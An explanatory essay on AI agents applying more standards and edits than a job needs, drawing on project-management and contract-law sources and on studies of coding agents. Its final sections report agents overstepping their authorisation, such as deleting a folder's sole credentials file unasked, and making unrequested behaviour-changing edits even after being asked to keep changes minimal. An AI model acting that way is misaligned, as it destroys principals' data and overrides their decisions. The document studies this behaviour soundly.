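# When AI agents apply more standards than the job needs

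## What does it mean to over-apply a standard?

Over-application is the error of holding work to a standard it does not need. A standard here is a written rule of good practice that someone can check the work against. Professions, industry bodies, governments and firms issue standards such as fire codes for buildings, citation styles for journals, and rules on the contrast between text and background on a web page. Most standards are sound, but a sound standard can still be wrong for a particular job, as when a builder fits a garden shed with hospital fire doors.

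AI agents can easily make this error. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. A current agent can recall many standards and do much of the work they call for in minutes or hours, so it is less limited than a human contractor by lack of knowledge or by the effort involved. The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for. The brief is everything the principal has told the agent about the job: the request itself, earlier messages, attached documents, and any file of standing instructions that the agent reads before it starts.

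Suppose a principal asks an agent for a demo of a program for booking meeting rooms. The principal needs it by Thursday, wants invented data in it, will show it to eight colleagues and will then delete it. An agent could connect at least four standards with that job:

- WCAG 2.2 AA. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines so that people with disabilities can use web pages. The guidelines have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws and contracts most often name AA.
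- OWASP ASVS. The Application Security Verification Standard, from the non-profit software-security foundation OWASP, is a long checklist of security requirements, also in three levels.
- SOC 2-style audit logs. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. Companies that want such a report usually keep logs of who did what and when, as evidence.
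- 90% test coverage. Many firms have a house rule that automated tests must run some minimum share of a program's lines, here 90%.

The brief mentions none of the four, and nothing in it forbids them.

### Why a short brief leaves most requirements unsaid

Prompts normally leave some requirements unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, where a prompt omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent results. Their example is an AI trip adviser whose developer specified the tone and the task but forgot to mention visas. They give two reasons why such gaps persist. People expect a language model to fill in the obvious with common sense, as a human would, so they start with a minimal request and add an instruction only after something goes wrong. Many requirements are also hard to think of in advance because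 they apply only under some condition, as with a visa reminder, which is unnecessary for a domestic trip.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave hired annotators complete instructions to convey through a chat interface. The annotators passed on the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

Human clients also make requests that can be met in very different ways. In *Above and beyond*, Brotz (2002) describes a cruise line that asked her software consultancy for "reports to analyze and compare the brands". A stack of printed tables would have met that requirement. The company got an internal website with charts that managers could click through to see the underlying figures. Both were in scope, but they differed greatly in price.

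An agent with a short brief therefore has to guess the missing requirements, and Yang and colleagues measured how well language models do this. They listed 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a task, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones. Professional standards are mostly conditional (a rule on audit logs applies only if there is something worth auditing), so they belong to the category that models guessed worst. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so today's agents probably miss fewer requirements. But the experiment scored outputs only on requirements that at least one human annotator had judged important.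 It had no general penalty for meeting requirements that nobody wanted, so it provides little evidence about over-applying standards.

Yang and colleagues focused mainly on developers, whose prompts must serve many users. They thought gaps matter less in one-off requests, since a user can try again. An agent's job is often one-off too, but redoing an afternoon of the agent's work takes longer than rephrasing a question in a chat.

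### Gold-plating and scope creep

Project managers had names for unrequested work long before there were AI agents. Larson and Larson (2009), in *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them*, define a project's scope as the extent of what it will produce and the work needed to produce it. They define scope creep as growth beyond that extent, unless the right person approves it. *Scope and stakeholder management*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, quotes PMI's lexicon, which defines scope creep as uncontrolled expansion of scope without adjustments to time, cost and resources. Blanchard, in *Managing the Scope*, a chapter of an open college textbook, calls approved expansion "scope evolution". Blanchard's example of scope creep is a kitchen renovation that was meant to replace the cabinets and countertops, but someone decides at the last minute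 to replace all the appliances as well.

Brotz defines gold-plating as giving the customer extras such as bonus functionality, higher-quality components or better performance. Many authors distinguish it from scope creep by who started the extra work. *The scope crept, the risks leapt!* (Walker, 2012) describes a project in which the sponsor keeps adding features and team members gold-plate their own tasks without the manager's knowledge.

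Usage varies a good deal, though. Abramovici (2000), in *Controlling scope creep*, makes the same distinction but calls both kinds scope creep, external when it comes from customers and internal when it comes from engineers. Larson and Larson treat gold-plating as one cause of scope creep. The Association for Project Management's *What is scope creep and how can we mitigate it?* lists several definitions, and in one of them only the client can cause scope creep. Marzi (2022), in *On the Nature, Origins and Outcomes of Over Featuring*, reviewed 59 documents on excessive product development and found that the terms are widely confused. In his classification, gold-plating exceeds the customer's needs and scope creep exceeds the plan.

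Here, gold-plating means extra work that the one doing the job adds and the principal did not request. Scope creep means growth of a job beyond its agreed limits, whoever causes it. The two overlap, but a loose brief may have hardly any agreed limits to exceed, as with the cruise line's reports. An agent can gold-plate heavily without leaving the scope, and a manager who watches only for scope creep will miss it.

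Over-application differs from ordinary gold-plating in the source of the extra work. Larson and Larson describe an analyst who talked a sales executive into an animated component for a web page because it was nifty, which anyone can see was a whim. An audit log is backed by a respected framework, so it is much harder for the agent, and the principal reading its report, to recognise as an extra.

### Three forms

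An agent can over-apply a standard in three ways. The first is to meet a standard that does not apply to the job. SOC 2 concerns companies that hold other people's data as a service. The room-booking demo has no customers, no real data and no auditor, so no one would benefit from audit logs.

An agent can also pick a relevant standard and meet it at a higher level than the job needs. Accessibility matters for the demo because eight people have to read the screen and use it, but they don't need a formal check of every screen against every AA criterion, with a written report of conformance. LibreTexts' *Glossary*, part of an open textbook, defines quality in project management as the degree to which a deliverable fulfils its requirements, and grade as a rank among things that have the same use but different technical characteristics. Going beyond the accessibility requirement raises the demo's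 grade but not its quality, since the requirement was already met.

Finally, an agent can follow a standard against a choice that the principal has expressly made. The principal fixed Thursday. If the agent holds the demo back until Friday because the tests cover only 70% of the lines, it has put a house rule ahead of the principal's date. The same goes for a log that the agent stores separately so that it survives deletion, when the principal said that everything would go. (Some standards protect third parties or have the force of law, and there the principal's choice does not settle the matter.)

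### Three harms

Over-application costs money. Abramovici warns contractors that anything beyond the minimum requirements comes out of their own profit, and may also threaten the schedule and increase risk. An agent's labour is cheaper than an engineer's, but computing time still costs money, and the principal has to read, understand and perhaps repair whatever the agent adds. The expense can also continue after delivery. Marzi recounts how Mercedes-Benz built some 600 non-essential features into its cars and later removed them because they caused electronic faults, complaints and extra support work.

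It also causes delay, often in a part of the job unrelated to the extra work. In the main case study of Larson and Larson, a company is installing software to calculate sales commissions. A developer who is ahead of schedule offers to code a quick link to the accounting system, which is outside the project's scope. The link takes longer than he expected, so he never finishes testing the unusual cases in the commission system. The company goes live on the planned date with software that gets some of those cases wrong.

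The remaining, less obvious harm is that the agent overrides someone else's decision, which can happen even when the extra work is good and free. Millhollan (2008), in *Scope change control*, borrows the formula V = R − E, in which the value a customer perceives is what they get minus what they expected. He advises project managers to aim for zero or slightly above, and suggests that anything higher could count as gold-plating if it has a cost. On that view, a flawless extra that costs nothing seems harmless. Larson and Larson argue instead that developers should not decide on added functionality, whether or not it adds value, because the decision belongs to the people with the authority to make it.

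For agents, Larson and Larson's view is the stronger one, for two reasons. The first is that the principal usually knows things that are not in the brief. EBSCO's reference entry *Scope creep* describes separate groups building the four walls of a house. One group moves its wall a few inches, which looks like an improvement from where that group stands, and the walls no longer meet. The principal of the room-booking demo may want it to look rough so that the eight colleagues feel free to criticise it. A polished version with a login page would draw politer and less useful comments, and even a skilled agent could not learn this from the brief.

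The other reason is that if an agent replaces a stated choice whenever it has a better idea, the principal can no longer rely on any statement in the brief. The principal then has to inspect the whole result to find out which instructions the agent followed. This inspection is necessary even when every substitution is an improvement, and it takes up much of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating.

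Asking first is useful even when the agent expects the principal to agree, because that expectation is only the agent's own estimate. Brotz quotes a well-known exam guide by Rita Mulcahy, which warns that teams add things based on their impression of what the customer would like, and that the impression may be wrong. Proposing the extra takes a sentence and keeps most of its benefit. Abramovici has engineers give their ideas for improvements to the project manager and spend no further time on them, and the manager saves the ideas for the period after delivery. Brotz is friendlier to extras, and wants the customer to approve a margin for them at the outset, as a percentage of the budget. Her proposal is compatible with the objection to overriding the principal, since the customer has already agreed to additions within that margin.

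### The demo with none, some and all of the standards

The table shows what the agent might deliver if it ignored the four standards, applied only the parts of each that the job needs, or met all four in full.

| Standard | None | Some | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCAG 2.2 AA | Pale grey text; booking works only with a mouse | Dark text, labelled buttons, booking also works from the keyboard | A check of every screen against every A and AA criterion, with a report |
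| OWASP ASVS | A stray symbol in a typed name can break the page | The program treats typed names as plain text | Accounts, passwords, timed sessions, permissions for different users |
| SOC 2-style logs | No log | No log | A lasting record of every login and booking |
| 90% test coverage | No tests | A test that two people cannot book the same room for the same hour | Tests that run 90% of all lines, including the login and the log |

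If the agent applies none of the standards, the demo is ready soonest but may embarrass the principal. Grey text is hard to read on a projector, and a double booking in front of eight colleagues would ruin the presentation.

The middle version takes slightly longer, and each addition is there because the brief says people will look at the screen, type their names and try to book rooms. Tailoring means choosing, reducing or dropping parts of a standard for a particular job, and recording why. Here the agent could record its reasons in two sentences of its closing message, one of them explaining that there is no log because the data are fictional and the principal will delete the program.

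With all four standards applied, most of the code has nothing to do with booking rooms. Meeting one standard also adds work under the others. Security requirements lead the agent to build a login, and then the new login screens need an accessibility check (WCAG 2.2 has an AA criterion specifically for logins), the log has to record each login, and the coverage rule applies to all of the new code. The demo may not be ready by Thursday, and if it is, eight people will have to create passwords before they can click on a sample room.

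### The opposite error

An agent can also leave out a standard that the job needed, which is under-application. Project managers face the same risk. The LibreTexts glossary defines scope management as making sure that a project includes all required work and only required work, two aims that work against each other. Larson and Larson use the term "scope kill" for a process so rigid that managers turn away changes that would have benefited the project. Gary, in *Will Project Creep Cost You—or Create Value?*, points out that the wrong additions push a project over budget, while refusing the right one may lose a major opportunity. An instruction to apply fewer standards would therefore only replace one error with the other. The agent has to calibrate how strongly it presumes that a standard applies unless the brief or the context shows otherwise. A single fact can change the strength of that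 presumption. If one of the eight colleagues uses a screen reader, much of the accessibility work that looked excessive becomes the first thing to do, and if the principal replaces the invented bookings with real ones that include names, the case for a login becomes stronger.

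## When does a standard apply to a job whose brief does not mention it?

Buyers and sellers also leave requirements out of their agreements, and when they disagree about one, a court has to decide whether it was part of the deal. Contract law therefore contains a long record of how courts have answered the question an agent faces, and why.

### Compulsory, presumed and optional standards

A standard is compulsory if the law imposes it and the principal cannot waive it. For example, a landlord cannot release an electrician from wiring rules that protect the tenants. A presumed standard applies unless the parties agree otherwise. All other standards are optional and apply only if someone asks for or promises them.

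Article 35 of the United Nations sales convention (CISG), which governs many sales across borders, requires goods to match the contract. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the goods must also be fit for the purposes that such goods ordinarily serve, and for any particular purpose the buyer made known to the seller. The rule on particular purposes does not apply if the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill, or had no good reason to. UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, describes these requirements in its digest of cases as presumed but not mandatory.

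The same standard can be compulsory for one job and optional for another. The CISG Advisory Council's *Standards and Conformity of the Goods under Article 35 CISG* (2018), an opinion by a group of legal scholars, explains that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory when a state writes it into regulation, and nearly mandatory when most firms in a sector apply it or a dominant buyer insists on it. An agent that knows only a standard's name and reputation therefore cannot tell whether it is compulsory for a particular job.

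### The New Zealand mussels

In the *New Zealand mussels case* (1995), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, had to decide how far the presumptions of Article 35 extend. A Swiss company had sold 1,750 kilograms of mussels to a German fish importer for $6,475 and delivered them to a storage facility in Germany in January 1992. German inspectors found between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams of cadmium, a toxic metal, per kilogram in four of the bags. A Swiss laboratory measured 0.875, and a laboratory hired by the importer found 1 milligram in three samples.

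A summary of the appeal court's ruling, Oberlandesgericht Frankfurt's *Case 84* (1994), gives the German limit as 0.5 milligrams and describes it as statutory, but for mussels it was only a guideline of the federal health agency. Following a practice from the meat trade, the authorities usually treated food as unfit to eat once it exceeded twice the guideline. The importer refused to pay.

The importer lost in all three courts, though the judges disagreed on why. The appeal court thought the mussels fit to eat even above twice the guideline, because people rarely eat many mussels in a short time. The Bundesgerichtshof had doubts about that, and accepted that such mussels might be hard to sell in Germany. But it held that the German rules were not part of the contract. The seller had agreed to deliver to a German warehouse, but this was not a promise that the mussels could be sold in Germany,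 let alone that they would meet particular German rules. The importer also had not shown that average New Zealand mussels contain less cadmium.

The decisive reason was that a foreign seller cannot be expected to know rules and official practices that are hard to find out from abroad, while the buyer can be expected to know its own country's rules and tell the seller about them.

The court also said the German standard would have counted if Switzerland had the same one, or if the importer had warned the seller about it and had justifiably relied on the seller's expertise. An order that read "these must pass German cadmium checks" would probably have reversed the result. The standard might also have counted if the seller knew or should have known about it because of special circumstances, such as a branch in Germany, a long business connection with the buyer, frequent exports to Germany or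 advertising there. The court did not decide whether any of these would be enough, because the importer had alleged none of them.

Later decisions in UNCITRAL's digest partly answer this question. A seller of cheese had to meet the labelling rules of the buyer's country because, after several months of dealings, it must have known where the cheese was going. Arbitrators held a seller of medical devices to the safety regulations of the buyer's country because of special circumstances, and a court let the award stand. A third seller's advertising and sales in the buyer's country might have been enough to bind it, but it had made clear that the buyer was responsible for compliance.

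The Advisory Council favours local standards more than the mussels court did. In its view, a seller who knows where the goods will be used should normally find out what standards apply there and meet them. It lists 14 factors for deciding whether a standard binds the seller. Past dealings, a standard's prominence and easy access to information about it count in favour. Factors against include a low price, great complexity, competing standards of similar standing, and a buyer who helped design the goods without mentioning the standard. The council also warns against inferring an unspoken agreement lightly, since a buyer who wants a standard can write it into the contract.

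The main reason behind the mussels ruling largely doesn't apply to an AI agent. An agent can often recall a foreign guideline or look it up in seconds, so it can rarely claim not to know it. If ignorance were the only limit on which standards apply to a job, nearly every standard an agent has read about would bind it. Another limit is needed, and English law has one.

### Why a reasonable addition is not enough

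English courts add an unwritten term to a contract only when the contract needs it. The leading modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). The retailer Marks and Spencer rented several floors of a London building and paid its rent a quarter in advance. It used its right to end the lease on 24 January 2012, when it had already paid up to 24 March. It wanted the last two months' rent back, about £150,000 in basic rent on one of its leases, but the lease had no clause for a refund.

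The request seems fair, and the High Court granted it, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused it. A court may add a term only if the contract cannot work commercially without it, or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. The term must also appear fair, but fairness is not enough, and neither is the fact that both sides would have agreed to the term if someone had suggested it at the time.

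Lawyers differ on how strict the test for implying a term into a contract is. Tandy (2015), in *Defining necessity*, calls it a test of strict necessity. Falcon Chambers, a set of barristers, stresses in *Supreme Court decision in Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas* that the necessity is not absolute, and that a judge should ask whether the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without the term. Practical coherence is the more useful idea for an agent, because hardly any feature of a program is absolutely necessary.

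An agent that adds audit logs because any sensible principal would have agreed to them is relying on an argument that failed when Marks and Spencer made it in court. It would do better to ask whether the work would fail at its purpose without the logs.

### Express terms outrank custom

American commercial law gives trade practices more weight, but anything the parties wrote takes priority. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states enact with small changes. Its section 1-303, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines a usage of trade as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that a party is justified in expecting it. It can supplement an agreement or give its words a special meaning. But anyone relying on it must prove as a fact that the practice exists and how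 far it extends, and a published recommendation alone does not prove that. An agent applying this rule would need some evidence that people who build throwaway demos usually reach 90% test coverage before presuming that standard applies.

Where custom and contract seem to conflict, the court first tries to read them as consistent. If it cannot reasonably do so, it applies a fixed ranking:

1. the express terms of the agreement
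2. the course of performance, meaning how the parties have behaved under this agreement
3. the course of dealing, meaning how they behaved in earlier transactions
4. the usage of trade

Trying first to reconcile an instruction with a standard keeps an agent from reading too much into the instruction. "Make it quick" does not cancel the need for readable text, because the agent can deliver both. But an instruction to delete everything afterwards conflicts with a log designed to survive deletion, so the agent should follow the instruction. English law protects express terms in a similar way. Falcon Chambers writes that a court will not imply a term that "lies uneasily" with them. The ranking also puts the principal's own history above industry habits. If the principal happily accepted five earlier demos without automated tests, that is better evidence of what the job needs than a testing handbook.

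### The tugs without radios

All these rules concern two parties arranging their own affairs. *The T.J. Hooper*, an American shipping case, involved other people's property as well.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. A gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The day before, government radio forecasts had predicted strengthening winds, and four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried only their captains' private radio sets, neither of which worked properly. No statute required tugs of this type to carry a receiver.

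Two courts held the tug owner liable, for different reasons. At trial, Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, heard one captain testify that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and concluded that carrying one was almost universal. On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found no such custom, because only one company equipped its tugs with radios and the rest left that to their crews. He still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

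Hand insisted on this precaution because a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, it warned of dangers that a crew could learn about in no other way, and tugs towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre. He expressly left other vessels aside, and he thought that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence. So the ruling does not support treating every good practice as a duty.

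The coal's owners had contracts for its carriage on the barges, but they were not parties to the towing contract between the barge owner and the tug owner. Both courts still allowed them to recover from the tugs. The tug owner therefore owed care to people who had no chance to ask for a radio in the towing contract. Neither judge had to decide whether the barge owner could have waived the radio, but it is hard to see why a waiver should have defeated the coal owners' claims.

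A principal can accept risks on their own behalf, but not on behalf of customers or strangers. If an agent's work could injure such people, the agent shouldn't leave out an easy, effective precaution just because the brief doesn't mention it or others in the industry neglect it.

### The tests applied to the room-booking demo

An agent should begin with the law and other people's safety, since the principal cannot waive either. The bookings are invented, so the demo starts with no personal data to protect. Adding the accounts and passwords listed in OWASP ASVS would change that, because some of the eight colleagues would type a password they use elsewhere, and the program would then hold passwords worth stealing. Leaving out the login avoids both the work and the risk. The agent should also keep the demo off the public internet. Like the radio, this precaution is a small burden and protects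 people who are not party to the agreement.

Express terms come next, so the Thursday deadline outranks the 90% coverage rule. But if the principal's standing instructions include the coverage rule, it is also an express term, and section 1-303 does not rank one express term above another. The agent then has to ask the principal, or deliver on Thursday and report the lower coverage.

By the necessity test, the version of the demo that applied only some of each standard is the better one. A booking program that allows double bookings lacks practical coherence, but the demo does its job without a report on every WCAG criterion.

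Facts like those in the mussels case could still turn an optional standard into a presumed one. For example, the principal might mention that an auditor will attend, or that customers will use the same code next month. Like an importer telling the seller about the cadmium rules, either remark would give the agent a reason to reconsider the log.

### Where the analogy with an AI agent fails

A seller who neglects a standard may have to pay damages, and one who exceeds it bears the extra cost, so sellers have reasons to avoid both errors. An AI agent bears neither cost. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Freshfields, it starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable. Responsibility falls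 on people and companies, often including the principal.

The agent and its principal also don't negotiate a price. The Advisory Council regards price as a powerful indicator, and thinks an unusually low one can even show that the goods were not meant to meet any standard. A principal usually pays the same rate for an agent's computing time whether the job is a demo or a hospital system, so the agent has to infer the desired quality from other facts, such as the deadline, the audience and how long the work will be used.

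An omission from a brief is also weaker evidence of intent than an omission from a contract. The Supreme Court gave weight to Marks and Spencer having a full, professionally drafted lease, in which the parties could have provided for a refund. A two-line request typed between meetings doesn't support the inference that its omissions were deliberate. If an agent applied the necessity test to such a request as strictly as a court does, it would often leave out things the principal wanted.

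Language models are fairly good at working out what a document leaves unsaid. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something idiosyncratic. Their accuracy also fell when they could not see the contract. An agent with a short brief has much less to go on than a reader of a whole contract, and is most likely to guess wrong when the principal wants something unusual. Applying a standard the job doesn't need does the most damage in such cases, because it replaces a deliberate choice with the normal one.

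The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), is in some ways a closer model than the law of sales. It gives agents implied authority to do unstated things that the task requires. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this with the problem of aligning AI systems whose objectives are incompletely specified. It finds that computer science has good ways of making an agent do only what the principal wants, but has neglected loyalty and the interests of third parties.

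Unlike a judge, an agent can also ask the principal before doing the work. One court in UNCITRAL's digest held that a seller of heavy oil had no duty to inquire about the buyer's unusual pumps. That rule suits an agent less well, since an agent can often ask a one-line question and get an answer within minutes. But questions take up the principal's attention, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, so it should ask only about facts that would change the work and that the brief does not supply. It is worth asking whether any of the eight colleagues uses a screen reader, but not whether the demo needs an audit log, because the brief already settles that.

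## How often do AI agents do more than they were asked?

Most measurements of how often AI agents do more than they were asked come from programming, because researchers can take an addition out of a program, rerun the tests and see whether anything breaks. They usually study over-editing, which means changing more of an existing program than the task requires.

### Small repairs with a known answer

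To measure excess, a researcher has to know the smallest change that would have done the job. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, made sure they knew it by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions, each with a correct solution and a set of tests, and put one or two small errors into each, such as changing "<" to "<=" or shifting the end of a range by one. They kept a function only if its tests then failed. The minimal fix is to undo the errors. In half of the functions this means changing a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never affects more than two lines.

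They then asked language models to repair the functions and scored the repairs that passed the tests. The excess E is the size of the model's change minus the size of the minimal fix:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the corrupted function, M is the model's repair and G is the correct original. The distance d is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them. A repair that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Zhu and colleagues found an average excess of 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings.

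Models differ widely in how much extra they do. For one function with an off-by-one error, researchers collected five repairs from each of 20 models. Among the models whose repairs all passed, each model's median repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines. The minimal fix changed one line, but one repair by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines that checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. This range comes from a single bug, so it may not be typical. The differences were also large across the full set of functions. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting repaired 82% of them, and its repairs had more than four times the excess of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

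A large repair may fix the bug in a different but reasonable way. To check for this, an annotator examined 100 of the repairs with high excess without knowing their automatic scores. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternatives and could not decide on 4.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 largest repairs by type, and a repair could belong to several types. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the whole task again instead of patching the error. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 24% added features such as plots or reports.

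When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 combinations, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller edits did not reduce correctness. Still, two thirds of the excess remained. The principal had expressly asked the model to avoid these unnecessary edits, so they were no longer wrong guesses about an unstated preference.

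Neither a larger model nor more reasoning reliably reduced the excess, but training did. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate minimal repairs, worked very well on the kinds of bug it was trained on. But the model repaired only 46% of bugs of new kinds, and its score on a general coding test dropped from 32.6% to 17.7%.

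Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out repairs and receives a reward for each, gave better results. A repair that passed the tests earned 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair earned −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. The trained model repaired 78% of the new kinds of bug with an average excess of 0.050, and its general coding score did not fall. When the reward depended on correctness alone, the model repaired 74% with an excess of 0.189, so most of the over-editing remained.

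### Testing a patch block by block

Larger jobs have no single minimal fix to compare with. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) dealt with this by removing parts of the finished work. They collected 7,660 runs in which GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, had solved its task using one of 18 models, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on user-reported problems in Python projects. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly requests for new features, in five programming languages.

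A patch is the set of changes that the agent submits. The researchers divided each patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They put one unit back to its original state, reran the task's tests, restored the unit and moved on to the next. A unit is needed if the tests fail without it. Necessity precision (NP) is the share of needed units in a patch:

NP = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

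In this formula k is the number of units, and nᵢ is 1 if the tests fail without unit i and 0 if they still pass.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads dates. It should return nothing when given an empty text, but it reports an error. An agent's patch has four units: a check on the input's type, a line that logs debugging information, the fix, and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the fix is missing, so NP = 1/4.

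On SWE-bench tasks, the median model changed less program code than the developers who had originally solved them, at 0.86 times as many lines. Counting everything in the agents' patches raises the ratio to 2.33, but that compares whole patches with only the developers' source code, because the benchmark keeps the developers' tests in a separate file. Without test files, the ratio is 1.09.

The researchers count an edit as extra if the task's tests do not need it or if it changes a test file. (They could not grade edits to test files, because the benchmark resets those files before it runs the tests.) The composition of these extra edits depends heavily on the kind of job:

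| Extra edits | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Program code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

Most of the remaining edits are to comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, a much larger share of the excess edits is to code, possibly because a request for a new feature leaves more unspecified than a bug report does.

On average, 11% of the code units in a SWE-bench patch and about 20% of those in a DeepSWE patch were not needed to pass the tests. The 11% figure understates the excess because many patches have only one code unit, and these automatically count as having no unneeded code. In SWE-bench patches with at least two code units, about a quarter of the units were unneeded.

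When Goel and colleagues tested most of the unneeded code units on SWE-bench, 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error message for some inputs. Reviewers therefore cannot skip them. Of 3,987 unneeded units, 83% entered the patch as part of the fix itself, and only 154 were left over from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging.

More capable models did not reliably leave less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between solution rate and NP. The DeepSWE sample of 17 models is too small to establish a firm rule, but the correlation gives no reason to expect over-editing to disappear as models improve.

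Removing the excess afterwards only partly works. The researchers showed models their own patches, or in a few cases those of a closely related model, and asked them to justify every block and drop the rest. The models removed 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they removed was needed. An automatic method removed each unit that could be deleted without failing the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Asking for restraint in advance may not be enough either. Goel and colleagues cite work by Luo and others in which prompts for minimal changes barely helped on whole projects, unlike the clause that Zhu and colleagues tried on single functions.

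### Do agents over-edit more than human developers?

If code counts as needed only when the task's tests require it, agents leave slightly less unneeded code than the developers who originally solved the SWE-bench tasks. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less, and only three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers left about the same amount.

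But tests do not cover everything a developer intended, so Goel and colleagues added a stricter check on SWE-bench. For each code unit that was not needed to pass the tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. If the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, they reclassified the unit as needed. They treated the developers' own units the same way. A third definition counts a unit as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour in any way.

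| A code unit is needed if removing it | Unneeded, agents | Unneeded, developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes the tests fail or loses behaviour found in the developer's patch | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes the tests fail or changes any behaviour | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Under the stricter check, the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind, mainly because the check uses the developer's patch as the reference for both. A developer's unit always agrees with the patch it belongs to, so it passes if it affects behaviour at all, and 84% of the rechecked developer units did. An agent's unit passes only if the developer's patch has the same effect, which was true of 35%. In another 45% of cases, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch with the unit removed, meaning the agent had changed something the developer had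 left alone.

The stricter check is more informative for a principal who wants what the developer wanted, but it is unfair to an agent that noticed a real problem the developer had missed. Separating these cases would require asking reviewers which units they would remove, which Goel and colleagues have left to future work.

### Some of the excess is useful

Tests are the largest group of extra edits on SWE-bench, and many of them are worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the code that the agents had changed, across 271 tasks, and checked which tests caught them. The agents' added tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' new or strengthened tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total.

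The added tests caught 73% of the bugs in needed code and 31% of those in unneeded code. Some tests existed only because of the unneeded code. In patches that had both added tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test edits referred to something found only in the unneeded code.

The value of a test also depends on how long people will use the program. An open-source project may run a new test for years, while the room-booking demo won't be used after one meeting. Counting every added test as waste would therefore exaggerate over-editing on SWE-bench, but the 68% does not justify adding the same tests in every job.

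### Actions outside the permitted scope

An agent can also do too much without changing any code. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harmless requests where they have to work out what they are allowed to touch. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, called .env.old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

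The researchers built 500 scenarios and defined in advance, for each one, actions that the user had not authorised. They recorded the agent's commands and compared the files before and after each run. They counted a run as overeager if the agent took at least one of these actions. In about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models, the share of overeager runs ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

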